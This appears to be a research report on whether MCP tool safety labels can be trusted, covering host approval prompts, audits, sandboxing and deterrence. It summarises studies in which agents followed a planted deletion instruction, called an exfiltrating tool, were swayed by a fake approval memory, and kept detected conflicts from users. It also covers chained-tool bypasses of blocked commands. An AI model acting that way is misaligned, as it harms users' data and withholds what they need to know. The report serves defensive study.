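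Whether anyone asks the user depends on both the server and the host, so Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host. They weighted the tools to represent the wider set of flagged tools and counted all hosts equally.

By default, 60.7% of the pairs with applications and 74.9% of the pairs with all 41 hosts had no enforced approval. Applications prompted the user in 31.9% of their pairs, and servers did in 2.9%. The results therefore depend mostly on which hosts are in the sample. Adding the seven closed-source applications lowers the 60.7% to 47.5%.

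These percentages describe combinations of software, not how often people lose data. A little-used chat program counts as much as VS Code, and a tool that nobody calls counts as much as a popular one. Users can also make the defaults stricter or looser.

Five low-cost models were tested on four SDKs with no approval step. Four of them followed a planted instruction to delete a note in 479 of 960 runs, while the fifth never did.

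### If hosts asked about every tool not labelled safe

Yao and colleagues then calculated what would happen under other rules. The last two columns of the table show how often users would be prompted about a tool that the flagging program had marked as suspicious but turned out not to be destructive.

| Rule | Destructive, unapproved: applications | Destructive, unapproved: all hosts | Harmless, user asked: applications | Harmless, user asked: all hosts |
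|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current defaults | 60.7% | 74.9% | 32.5% | 19.9% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 69.1% | 35.2% | 23.7% |
| Every host asks unless a tool is labelled read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 5.4% | 82.6% | 82.4% |

If more hosts relayed servers' questions to users, it would barely help, because so few servers ask any. If destructive tools instead refused to run until a person had answered through the host, none would run unapproved, but 71.0% of the pairs of a destructive tool and a host application would end in a refusal, because most hosts can't relay the question.

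The third rule would make by far the largest difference. Out of 1,000 pairs of a destructive tool and an application, 607 now run without approval, and the rule would reduce this to 54. In all 54, the supplier has declared the destructive tool read-only or non-destructive, and the server doesn't prompt the user either. The figure is the same for applications and for all hosts because every host would follow the same rule, so only the tools' labels and the servers' own checks would affect it.

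However, this rule would give some users less protection than they have now. The code editor Zed currently prompts users before every ordinary tool call, so a supplier gains nothing from a false label. If Zed adopted the rule, it would stop prompting users about the 5.4% of destructive tools that are falsely labelled safe.

The 5.4% also leaves out the tools that the flagging program missed. Adding them raises the figure for all hosts to at least 10.6%, compared with 77.3% under current defaults. The 10.6% is a minimum because the researchers assumed that any tool the program did not find at all had no label. The missed tools are probably more likely to be falsely labelled safe than the flagged ones, because the program searched partly for destructive labels and so flagged too many honestly labelled tools.

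Neither figure is precise. In a sample of 269 tools, 5.4% would be only about 15. Some of the labels may also reflect honest disagreement about what counts as destructive.

Whether a host can safely skip a prompt depends on how many of the tools labelled safe are actually destructive. About 17% of the flagged tools judged harmless had a safe label. The sample contained 269 destructive tools and 97 harmless ones, so if that mix were typical, about 15 destructive tools and 17 harmless ones would carry safe labels. Nearly half the safe labels on flagged tools would then be false. This estimate is very rough, and the share among all tools labelled safe must be much lower, because most of them probably don't have names like `delete_file`. But it suggests that hosts shouldn't skip the prompt when a tool's name contradicts its label.

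The rule's main drawback is the extra prompts. Applications would ask users about harmless flagged tools in 82.6% of pairs, up from 32.5%. These figures exclude prompts for ordinary lookup tools that the program didn't flag, many of which also lack annotations.

Yao and colleagues also suggest a stricter version, in which hosts skip the prompt only for tools labelled read-only. This would catch tools falsely labelled non-destructive and avoid many disputes over what "destructive" means, but it would produce even more prompts.

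### Labels written when few hosts used them

The calculation assumes that suppliers would keep their current labels. Most suppliers wrote those labels when few hosts acted on them, so a false label brought little benefit, except perhaps to help with a directory listing. A supplier who mislabeled a tool by mistake might never have noticed, because the tool behaved the same in most hosts whether or not its label was right.

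If every major host skipped prompts for tools labelled safe, suppliers would have more reason to fill in the labels. Suppliers of harmless tools would label them to spare users the prompts, so the 82.6% would probably fall. Some suppliers of destructive tools would also label them safe, either to deceive users or to remove a dialog they found annoying, so the 5.4% could rise. Directories that reject false labels would discourage this, as would users who complained after losing files.

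Nobody has measured the net effect, and the 5.4% figure was measured under unusually weak incentives. A host that plans to rely on the labels should therefore treat that figure as a starting point and measure it again once the rule is in force.

### Reliability labels on search results

A host that doesn't act on labels itself could still show them to the model in the hope that the model will be more careful. Two recent experiments tested how models respond to labels, but neither used MCP's four annotations.

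Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, studied what agents do when a tool returns false information. In the part on labels, six models answered factual questions by searching the web. The researchers altered the search results to contain a plausible wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. They labeled the results as having "Low" or "High" reliability, told the models to take this into account, and counted how often a model repeated the wrong answer.

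| Model | No label | "Low" | "High" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 81.9% | 78.0% | 83.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 81.4% | 67.2% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.0% | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Average of all six | 75.4% | 70.3% | 74.9% |

All these results contained a wrong answer, so "Low" was an accurate warning and "High" was equivalent to a false safe label. On average, the warning reduced how often models repeated the wrong answer by only five percentage points, and the false label made almost no difference compared with no label. Every model repeated the wrong answer less often under "Low" than under "High", but the models mostly followed the search results whatever the label.

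GPT-OSS-20B did better with either label than with none. This suggests that having a label, or an instruction to consider it, made the model somewhat more careful regardless of the label's content.

Telling models to check conflicting results with further searches worked about as well as a "Low" label, reducing the average to 70.0% without making them less accurate when the results were correct. In a separate analysis of runs where one model repeated a wrong answer, the model mentioned a conflict in 63% of the available summaries of its reasoning but never warned the user in the corresponding replies.

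An agent that repeats a wrong fact under a "Low" label might still be less likely to call a tool labelled destructive, since repeating a fact and calling a tool are different decisions. The position of the label may also matter. *Same Payload, Different Channel* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) found that models treat text in a tool's description much more like an instruction than the same text in the tool's output. A label in a tool's definition might therefore influence models more than Yang and colleagues' labels did.

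### A warning that told agents to read the code

Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, put a much stronger label in the tool's description. The label warned that nobody had audited the tool and told the agent to read the tool's code before calling it, or not to use it if the code couldn't be read. Han tested three agent programs with three models each, giving them an ordinary request to report on the computer's status. The malicious tool claimed to do this but secretly sent private files to an attacker.

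| Tools available | Tool | Called without warning | Called with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless tool only | Harmless | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Both tools | Harmless | 82.8% | 38.3% |
| Both tools | Malicious | 82.2% | 2.2% |

The warning almost eliminated calls to the malicious tool, but it also made agents use the harmless one less. When agents had both tools and saw the warning, they used only the harmless tool in 65 of 180 runs and neither tool in 111. Han concludes that the warning made agents distrust both tools and didn't reliably help them identify the malicious one. That is broadly right, though the agents' choices weren't random, since they never called the malicious tool alone.

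The models differed widely. With both tools available, agents running one model called the harmless tool in 5% of runs, while agents running another called it in every run in two of the three agent programs. A host that added such a warning would have to retest it with each new model.

Avoiding the harmless tool hardly affected how many tasks agents finished. Agents with only that tool finished 96.7% of tasks with the warning and 98.9% without it, because they could get the same information by running commands on the computer. But avoiding the tool may not make the user safer. The tool can only report the computer's status, while an agent that can run commands can do almost anything the user can, and MCP annotations don't apply to those commands.

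The warning's effect depended heavily on its wording. In one of the agent programs, agents called the malicious tool in 10.0% of runs with the full warning and 86.7% with a shorter one that contained only an instruction to review the tool's behaviour and side effects. With a neutral text as long as the full warning, they called it in 96.7% of runs. The instruction to read the code, and to refuse if that was impossible, reduced the calls. A field such as `destructiveHint: true` contains no such instruction.

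The warning would also be less useful for a tool that runs on the supplier's own computers. The agent can't read its code, so the warning would amount to an instruction not to use the tool. A malicious supplier wouldn't write the warning, so the host would have to add it.

The warning was also easy to undermine. In the main experiment, it reduced the share of runs in which agents called the malicious tool from 90.6% to 9.4%. When Han gave the agent a false memory record that the user had already approved the tool, the share rose to 61.7%. When Han also added a note that such records were unverified, the share fell to 4.4%.

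### People who approve by habit

Yao and colleagues count a call as approved if a person has the chance to refuse it, whether or not that person reads the prompt. Many people apparently don't read it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high rate doesn't prove carelessness, but the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent asks them to approve.

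In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may pay more attention in real work. Anthropic also published the results to promote an automatic check that replaces the prompts and that blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, 13.6% is so far from careful review that these reservations probably don't change the basic conclusion.

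*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About a fifth said they approved requests by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. Nearly half said they read requests carefully, but people tend to overstate how careful they are. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

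Some users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 of them the user had allowed all actions without prompts. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompts didn't explain what the action would do to the user's files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how risky it is to turn prompts off.

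Asking people to set rules in advance may not solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues summarise an experiment by Yan with 113 participants, in which people who wrote their own rules blocked less unwanted behaviour than people who approved each action. The rule-writers had told the agent to "ask" in most cases, and then approved most of the unwanted actions it asked about.

Combining Anthropic's test with the third rule in Yao and colleagues' calculation gives a rough estimate of what the extra prompts would achieve. The rule would prompt users for about 95% of destructive tools. If users refused 13.6% of dangerous requests, they would stop only about 13% of dangerous calls, and perhaps 5% late in a long session. The real figures could be quite different, because the two studies used different hosts and kinds of action. But most of the apparent benefit of cutting the unapproved share of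 destructive tools from 60.7% to 5.4% depends on people reading the prompts.

The best argument for accurately labeling safe tools is that hosts could let them run without asking, so users would see fewer prompts and might read the remaining ones more carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who use coding agents, recommends letting low-risk actions proceed automatically and asking only about risky ones. It also proposes, as a hypothesis for later research, that developers review requests less closely as the number in a session grows. The decline in Anthropic's test fits that hypothesis.

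In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to approve read-only requests than other requests, and 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A host that displayed a false read-only label in its approval prompt could therefore make a user more likely to approve a harmful call.

Some hosts now let another model review the agent's actions. In August 2026, Anthropic began making such a check the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans, and Codex offers one as an option. The supplier's label may still matter, however. According to OpenAI's documentation, the Codex reviewer examines only actions that already need approval. If a supplier labels a deletion tool read-only and Codex therefore doesn't ask for approval, the call would presumably run before the user or the reviewer saw it.

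## How tool annotations can be checked

OpenAI and Anthropic both require annotations on the tools in their directories, and OpenAI also rejects tools whose annotations look wrong. Neither company says it tests every tool labeled read-only to see whether it changes anything. An auditor can check for this by reading the tool's code, running it on planted data or recording real calls. But about half of registered servers run only on the supplier's machines, where outsiders can't read the code. A host can restrict what a tool can do, so that a false label causes less harm.

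### What the directories require

OpenAI has the most detailed rules. In *Submit plugins*, it tells suppliers to set `readOnlyHint`, `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` on every tool. The submission site then scans the live server to fetch its tool list, and the supplier has to justify each value in writing. According to *Remote MCP server review requirements*, a justification can't override the value. If a supplier writes that a tool is "functionally read-only" but the server sends `readOnlyHint: false`, the supplier has to correct the server and have it scanned again.

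OpenAI also defines the terms more strictly than MCP does. A tool that writes logs or starts a job isn't read-only. A tool is destructive if it can do something irreversible "even in only select modes", which includes sending a message that can't be unsent. Anyone who wants a listing must therefore label a tool that sends email as destructive. The two documents also define `openWorldHint` differently. One applies it to any tool that reaches the public internet, including web search, and the other applies it to tools that can change something publicly visible.

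OpenAI says it may use automated scans or manual reviews, but doesn't explain how either tests an annotation. Suppliers provide the test cases, at least five that should work and three that the tool should refuse or handle safely. A supplier that mislabels a tool is unlikely to include a case that would reveal the false label.

Anthropic requires a title and either `readOnlyHint` or `destructiveHint` on every tool, and its submission site flags tools that lack them. By default, Anthropic scans a new server automatically and lists it with a "Community" label. It selects some of the most useful servers for a "Verified" review, in which people run a functional test of each tool. A functional test mainly shows that a tool works, so it can miss a tool that returns the right answer while also changing something it shouldn't. Anthropic warns users that "Verified" doesn't mean a security audit and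 that the developer can change the tools afterwards.

The official MCP registry has much looser rules. Model Context Protocol advises users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation" and removes only illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers. The registry verifies that publishers own the names they use, but Model Context Protocol leaves code scanning to others, such as package repositories and registries like GitHub's. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* describes a 2026 flaw in the ownership check that let some packages through unchecked whenever another registry limited the number of requests.

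### Evidence of enforcement

There is good evidence that directories enforce the presence of annotations. In a spring 2026 FAQ, Anthropic attributed 30% of its rejections to missing annotations. The FAQ's example puts `readOnlyHint` outside the `annotations` field, but the protocol expects it inside, so a supplier who copied the example exactly would still have no valid annotation. OpenAI's form blocks submissions that it classifies as incomplete, sometimes wrongly. In *MCP submission blocked*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a supplier reported that the form blocked their submission even though every tool had all three annotation values.

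There is less evidence on whether the annotations are accurate. OpenAI calls incorrect or missing labels "a common cause of rejection" without separating the two. The mismatch notice quoted in *Clarification needed on rejection feedback* also included a request to make sure no value was empty, so a missing value may have prompted the notice. Neither company seems to have published how many annotations it tested or how many were false.

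A reviewer who relies on written justifications also depends on the supplier's account of the tool. In *Understanding the rejecting conditions on a ChatGPT App*, another forum post, a developer is told that a tool for generating a checkout link should count as read-only because it creates no data. But generating the link could easily create a record at the payment company, in which case the tool wouldn't meet OpenAI's definition of read-only. The reviewer would have to look at what the tool does to find out.

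### Reading the code

Suppose a supplier labels this invented tool read-only:

```python
def find_old_files(folder, days, cleanup=False):
    old = [f for f in Path(folder).iterdir()
           if f.is_file() and age_in_days(f) > days]
    if cleanup:
        for f in old:
            f.unlink()
    return [f.name for f in old]
```

The tool lists files older than a given number of days. If the agent sets `cleanup` to true, the tool also deletes them with Python's `unlink` command, so the label is false.

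The simplest check is to search the code for commands that write, delete or send data. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) presents a program, mcp-sec-audit, that does this with a list of keywords and patterns. It sorts the matches into capabilities such as writing files, running commands and making network connections. An auditor can then compare these with the tool's label. Code that writes files contradicts a read-only label unless there is a good explanation, and a network call needs a closer look because the tool may be changing something on another machine.

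A search like this would catch `find_old_files` only if `unlink` were on the list. It could also wrongly flag a harmless line that contains a listed word. Huang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. When they tried the program on nine deliberately vulnerable servers, the code search flagged both servers written in Python and none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it can't yet analyse.

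Zha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Smith in Action*, collected 10,121 servers and found Python in only 44% of them, so a checker that reads only Python can't check the majority. Their own program, SCAN-MCP, handles ten languages. It matches each tool's name to the function that does the work, then gathers the other functions in the project that this function calls. Without the gathering step, the share of its reports that the researchers could confirm fell from 83% to 21%.

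Even so, SCAN-MCP could not find the right function for 10.7% of the tools. It also doesn't analyze the code in outside libraries. If `find_old_files` passed its list to a library that deleted the files, an auditor would see the call but not the deletion. App developers have the same difficulty seeing what data their libraries collect.

### Running the tool in a sandbox

A sandbox test shows what the tool does, whatever language its supplier used. The auditor installs the server on an isolated virtual machine and fills a folder with planted files, some old and some new. A script records each file's name and a fingerprint of its contents. The auditor then calls the tool, and the script records the files again. If a file has vanished or changed, the read-only label is false. The same method works for a test database or mailbox.

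This comparison misses changes in places the script didn't record, as well as temporary changes, such as a file the tool creates and then deletes. mcp-sec-audit therefore monitors the program's requests to the operating system during the test, including file access, commands and network connections. It tests each tool with inputs designed to provoke bad behaviour.

The sandbox test flagged all nine vulnerable servers, but Huang and colleagues included no harmless servers, so they couldn't measure false alarms. Five of the JavaScript servers also got the same risk score, 60.7 out of 100, although their flaws were as different as outdated packages and a misleading name. The monitor may have been reacting to something all five did, such as starting up, rather than to their flaws.

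The choice of inputs matters even more. If the auditor calls `find_old_files` without setting `cleanup`, nothing in the folder changes and the false label passes. One call with `cleanup` set to true shows that the label is false. Because an auditor can miss inputs like this, passing a sandbox test doesn't fully prove that a tool is read-only.

*MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) suggests how much a single run can miss. Of 19 servers that declared a capability to send data over the network, only five sent any during the test run. The sample is small and covers only network use, but deletion is probably at least as easy to miss, because it often happens only on request.

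Auditors can test tools better by using the code to choose the inputs. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) describes a system that looks for tools that reveal files they shouldn't. It searches the code for suspicious inputs, works out which files each tool ought to reach, and runs the tool with inputs that might make it reach others. It then checks whether the response includes the contents of planted files. An auditor of annotations could similarly find the `unlink` command, see that it depends on `cleanup`, and run the tool with that option on.

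### Watching real calls

Auditors can also check labels against ordinary use. A host can record each call's inputs next to the tool's label and, for a server on the user's machine, note which files the server changed. The first time an agent sets `cleanup` to true, the record would show deletions by a tool labelled read-only. Recording real calls covers inputs that no auditor thought of and tools that behave differently when tested, as Volkswagen's cars did, but it exposes a false label only after the tool has caused harm.

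For remote servers, the record of a tool call usually contains only the request and the reply. According to Anthropic's FAQ, the company collects both for calls made through its products. A directory with such records could search them for contradictions, such as a tool that is labeled read-only but reports deleting 14 files. The search would miss any changes that the reply doesn't mention, and it would raise privacy questions.

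### How often scanners are wrong

Auditors can't check tens of thousands of tools by hand, so they need software to narrow the search. Existing security scanners do this badly. In *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) assembled 64,611 servers, got more than 37,000 of them ready for live testing, and compared the scanners' results. The scanners flagged 96.89% of servers as risky, which wouldn't help anyone choose between servers even if the warnings were accurate. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were correct, and different scanners often gave inconsistent results.

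Zha and colleagues ran five scanners on the same 100 servers and tried to reproduce each reported problem in a sandbox.

| Scanner | Problems reported | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco's mcp-scanner | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Semgrep, a general code scanner | 141 | 27 | 19% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 191 | 70 | 37% |
| A language model reading the code on its own | 126 | 64 | 51% |
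| SCAN-MCP | 150 | 124 | 83% |

The researchers who checked the scanners' reports also built the best-performing scanner, though they applied the same test to all five. Some unconfirmed reports may be correct, because they counted a report as unconfirmed if they lacked a login or service needed to test it.

SCAN-MCP's high score came partly from filters that discarded doubtful reports. Without them, it made 519 reports, of which the researchers confirmed 168. The filters removed hundreds of false alarms but also 44 real problems. Tencent's scanner found 43 confirmed problems that SCAN-MCP missed.

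Other tests suggest that scanners miss many threats or give conflicting results. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), researchers generated 120 malicious servers, and the scanner mcp-scan detected four. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* describes a scan of about 19,000 servers in which one AI model flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities. The company passed a random sample of 2,287 to a different model, which agreed on only 438.

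These scanners look for security flaws, but a tool can have a serious flaw and a truthful label. For example, a deletion tool that can reach every file on the computer is dangerous even if its supplier has correctly labelled it destructive. Cisco's scanner came closest to checking labels, because Zha and colleagues used a setting that compares each tool's code with its written description. It found no genuine mismatch among 754 tools. A detector that Shi and colleagues built to make the same comparison flagged 11% of tools in a different sample, so Cisco's scanner probably missed many mismatches. Software that checked only whether a tool changes anything might do better than either, because it's easier to agree on whether a file was deleted than on what counts as a flaw.

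### Servers that hide their code

Afsar found that 49.7% of servers in the official registry were available only remotely on 22 August 2026, up from 42.6% on 14 July. Over the same period, the share that Afsar's local test could cover fell from 35.1% to 30.7%.

Hidden code is an especially big problem for the directories that require annotations, because they are mostly judging the labels of tools whose code they can't see. OpenAI's review covers MCP servers hosted at a public address, and Anthropic no longer accepts local servers except as part of a plugin. Neither company lists source code among the materials a supplier has to submit.

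A reviewer can still test a remote tool from outside, for example by comparing a test mailbox before and after calling a tool that searches email. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested 414 internet-facing servers for security problems this way. But the reviewer sees only changes to the account, so the mailbox will look the same even if the server keeps its own copy of every search.

The supplier may also know who is testing. OpenAI asks suppliers of tools that need a login to provide a demo account for reviewers, so a dishonest supplier could program the server to behave well for that account. Reviewers could make this harder by opening ordinary accounts under other names.

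### Changes after approval

A supplier can change a tool the day after it passes an audit. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) lists this among the threats to MCP as a *rug pull*, its usual name.

An auditor could try to predict which servers will change and recheck them. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tested this on the official registry, using 120 observations over 89 days that covered 19,099 servers. Rechecking the 5% of servers that had changed most in the past would have worked better than choosing at random. But it would have caught only about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions changed next, or about 10% when counting servers that had since joined the registry.

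Software can easily compare every tool definition with the approved one, so prediction isn't really necessary. For its directory, OpenAI periodically fetches each server's tools and compares their descriptions, input formats and annotations with the published versions. If a definition has changed, the old one stays in use until the new one passes automated checks. A supplier therefore can't add a read-only label to a published tool without the change being checked.

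This comparison doesn't cover the server's code. OpenAI keeps the approved definition but no copy of the code, and calls go to the live server. If the supplier of a remote `find_old_files` tool changed it to delete files on every call but left its definition alone, the comparison would not detect the change. Bharti's study has the same limitation because it tracked descriptions in the registry, not what the servers did.

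OpenAI's procedure could delay an honest correction. If a supplier adds deletion to a read-only tool and relabels it as destructive, the new code takes effect immediately, but ChatGPT keeps using the old read-only label until the new definition passes. OpenAI tells suppliers to keep their servers compatible with the old definition in the meantime, but it would be safer to apply more cautious labels immediately and delay only changes that make a tool look safer.

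For local servers, users can avoid unexpected changes by *pinning* a version, which means installing one exact release and refusing updates until someone has checked them. The official registry helps a little because publishers can't change the information about a version after publishing it, according to MCP Registry's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For a remote server, a host can pin only the tool's definition.

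### Tools that are destructive only with certain inputs

The label on `find_old_files` is accurate for most calls, but not all. The best fix is to split the tool in two, as Nuri advises for tools like `execute_sql`. Anthropic requires a similar split, rejecting any tool that accepts both reading and writing commands for a web service, even if its description explains the difference. OpenAI allows such tools but requires their labels to reflect the worst thing they can do.

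The label is hard to test under either rule. A tool with ten on/off options has 1,024 possible combinations of settings, and a tool that accepts any database query has a practically unlimited number of possible inputs. The auditor has to read the code to find the inputs that matter, but can't do this if the tool runs on a remote server.

The effect of a call can also depend on earlier calls. Zha and colleagues describe a server with one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but blocks dangerous ones such as `rm`, which deletes files. An attacker can use the first tool to write a script containing `rm` and then ask the second tool to run the script. The researchers confirmed 19 cases in which a sequence of tools caused harm. They couldn't reproduce any of the harms by running only the last tool of each sequence from a clean start. An auditor who tests tools one at a time would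 miss such effects.

A host could decide call by call, for example by letting `find_old_files` run freely unless `cleanup` is true, but someone would have to write a rule for each tool.

### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets anyone verify that the holder of a particular key approved a document and that nobody has altered it since. MCP doesn't require signatures from servers. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that adds them. A product called Enclawed already uses this system.

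In that system, the server publishes a short signed statement giving its identity, its publisher, its version and how sensitive the data it handles may be. Before using any tool, the host looks up the signer in its own list of trusted keys. It checks that the key hasn't expired, that the signer has the authority to approve that level of sensitivity, and that the signature is valid. It also checks that the level is high enough for the planned use and, if the statement names particular addresses, that the server is at one of them. Even if the server passes, the host allows only tools on a list that the host's operator has approved.

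These steps protect against impostors and against tools that the operator never approved, but they don't establish that a tool's label is accurate. Metere states that the system doesn't by itself stop an approved server from misbehaving within its approved tools. The signed statement doesn't contain the tools' annotations or code. If a supplier did sign a false read-only label, the signature would prove only who wrote it and that nobody had tampered with it, which could help when assigning blame.

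A signature from an independent auditor could be more useful. The auditor could sign a statement that it tested a package with a particular fingerprint and saw no changes made by the tools labelled read-only. A host could then check the fingerprint to confirm that it was installing the same package, and each new version would need a new statement. The statement's reliability would depend on the quality of the audit. With a remote server, the host has no package to compare, so it couldn't tell whether the server was still running the audited code.

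### Permissions that work even if the label is false

A host can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving each tool only the access that its label implies. If the host runs `find_old_files` in a container that can read the user's folder but not write to it, a call with `cleanup` set to true produces an error, and the files survive whether or not the supplier labelled the tool honestly. Huang and colleagues' program recommends this kind of restriction when it finds that a server reads files. For a tool labelled closed-world, the host can also cut off network access.

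The failed deletion is also evidence that the label may be wrong, since a read-only tool has no reason to try to delete a file. Each blocked attempt therefore justifies auditing the tool's label, and the user hasn't lost anything.

Restrictions are harder to apply to remote tools, which usually act on an online account. The user can sometimes let a server read the account but not change it, and the service that holds the account then refuses any deletion. But according to Anthropic's list of common questions, users grant this permission to a whole server, not to each tool. If a server offers nine tools that read email and one that deletes it, the server needs permission to delete, and a falsely labelled tool could use that permission too. Splitting the tools between two servers with separate permissions would solve this, but the user would have to log in twice.

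A tool's supplier often also runs the service the tool uses. Anthropic requires servers in its directory to use the supplier's own service or one the supplier is allowed to pass requests to. When the same company writes the label, runs the server and enforces the permission, the restriction protects users against the company's mistakes but not its dishonesty. This limitation may matter less when the company already holds the user's data, because it could delete the data without an agent calling a tool. An independent restriction is more valuable when an unfamiliar supplier's tool acts on files or accounts held elsewhere.

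## How much auditing would make a safe label worth acting on

On current figures, roughly 3.5% of the tools that suppliers label safe are probably destructive. At that rate, a host could reasonably skip the approval prompt when a mistake would cost a few hundred dollars, but not when it would cost several thousand. Audits can lower the rate by finding false labels and by making them unprofitable. But a supplier who can return under a new name loses little by getting caught, so a host needs a check on such suppliers before acting on their labels. Several numbers in this arithmetic are assumed because nobody has measured them.

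### The chance that a tool labelled safe is destructive

Three shares determine how far a host can rely on a safe label:

- *d*, the share of all tools that are destructive
- *f*, the share of destructive tools labelled safe
- *s*, the share of harmless tools labelled safe

Out of all tools, *df* are destructive with a safe label and (1 − *d*)*s* are harmless with one. The chance that a tool labelled safe is destructive, *q*, is the first group divided by the two together:

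q = df / (df + (1 − d)s)

Yao and colleagues' study of servers and hosts gives d = 0.21 and f = 0.054, and we assume s = 0.4. Of 10,000 tools, 2,100 would then be destructive, and 113 of those would be labelled safe. Of the 7,900 harmless tools, 3,160 would be labelled safe. So 113 of the 3,273 tools labelled safe, or 3.5%, would be destructive.

The assumed *s* of 0.4 is plausible. In the registry census by Trofimov and Novikov, publishers other than Pipeworx declared about 34.5% of their tools read-only or non-destructive, which implies an *s* of about 0.42 if the other two shares hold there too. But *s* could be much lower elsewhere. Shi, Fu and colleagues found annotations of any kind on only 17.5% of tools from popular GitHub servers, so *s* could hardly exceed 0.2 there. *s* could also rise if safe labels began to spare users more prompts.

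| Destructive tools labelled safe (f) | s = 0.17 | s = 0.4 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4%, as measured | 7.8% | 3.5% | 1.6% |
| 10.6%, the minimum after adding tools the study's program missed | 14% | 6.6% | 3.0% |
| 50%, assumed for deliberate mislabelling | 44% | 25% | 13% |

Across each row, the label becomes more reliable as more honest suppliers use it, even if the dishonest ones change nothing. In the bottom row with s = 0.4, a tool labelled safe has a 25% chance of being destructive, compared with 21% for a tool picked at random. The label would then be a mild warning sign, as TRUSTe's seal was in Edelman's data. When *f* equals *s*, *q* equals *d*, so the label gives no information about whether a tool is destructive.

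These percentages are shares of tools, not of calls. If agents mostly call a few popular tools from careful suppliers, the risk per call is lower. The risk is far higher for tools with names like `delete_file`, because *d* is higher among them.

### When a prompt is worth showing

An approval prompt prevents a loss only if the call would do unwanted damage and the user refuses it. On average, a prompt for a tool labelled safe therefore saves

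q × u × r × H

where *u* is the chance that a call to a falsely labelled tool does unwanted damage, *r* is the chance that the user refuses such a call, and *H* is the cost of the damage. The host should skip the prompt if this is less than the cost of asking.

In Anthropic's test, users refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, so r = 0.136. The other values are assumptions: u = 1%, H = $500, and a cost of ten cents per prompt, which is about ten seconds of someone's time at $36 an hour. If q = 3.5%, a prompt saves about 2.4 cents, which is less than it costs, so the host should skip it. If q = 25%, it saves 17 cents, so the host should ask.

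The two sides balance at a *q* of about 15%. This break-even point falls to 1.5% for damage of $5,000 and 0.15% for damage of $50,000. For damage of $50, asking is never worthwhile. The current *q* of 3.5% is therefore low enough for a tool that edits someone's shopping list but not for one that can reach a company's customer records.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A value of 1% for *u* suits an accidentally mislabelled tool that seldom does anything unwanted. A malicious tool might do damage on every call, which would make a prompt a hundred times as valuable. If users refused every harmful call, the break-even point for $500 of damage would fall from 15% to 2%, and the host should ask even at today's error rate. If they refused only 5% of harmful calls, as they might late in a long session, the break-even point would rise to 40%. It would rise because the prompt gives very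 little protection, not because the tools are safer, so the host would need another safeguard, such as denying the tool write access.

### Why suppliers might label honestly

The calculation so far treats *f* as fixed, but suppliers choose their labels, and their choices depend partly on whether anyone can check them.

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender whose message the receiver cannot verify. The sender reports only a rough range for what it knows, and the receiver learns more from the message when the two sides' preferences are closer. If their interests are completely opposed, the receiver learns nothing from the message, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. A careful supplier and a user want much the same thing, so an unchecked label can still carry some information. It carries much less when the supplier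 mainly wants to get rid of the prompts.

If a seller's claims can be checked, though, buyers can assume the worst about whatever the seller leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller whose boxes hold up to 100 apples. The seller may stay silent or make a vague claim, but cannot lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so. If the box has no label, they assume it is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. Milgrom (1979), in *Good News and Bad News*, similarly concluded that any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable to the product.

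MCP by default treats an unlabeled tool as risky, just as the buyers in Grossman's example assume the worst about a seller who discloses nothing. This gives suppliers of harmless tools a reason to label them. But Grossman's argument also requires that sellers cannot lie. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* points out that the argument holds only if the law against fraud is strong enough to keep sellers truthful, and MCP has no such enforcement.

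Grossman also considers products whose quality is too costly to verify. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can tell when it breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns instead of a claim about quality. A tool supplier could promise to compensate users if a tool labelled read-only deletes their files. Users could prove the deletion from a log even if nobody had reviewed the code, and the promise would be expensive only for suppliers whose labels were false.

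### The deterrence condition

Most audits fall between these two cases, because a lie is possible but may be found out. Let *g* be what a supplier gains from a false label, *p* the chance that an audit detects it, and *L* what the supplier loses on detection, including any of the gain it has to give up. The expected profit from the false label is g − pL, so it doesn't pay when

pL ≥ g

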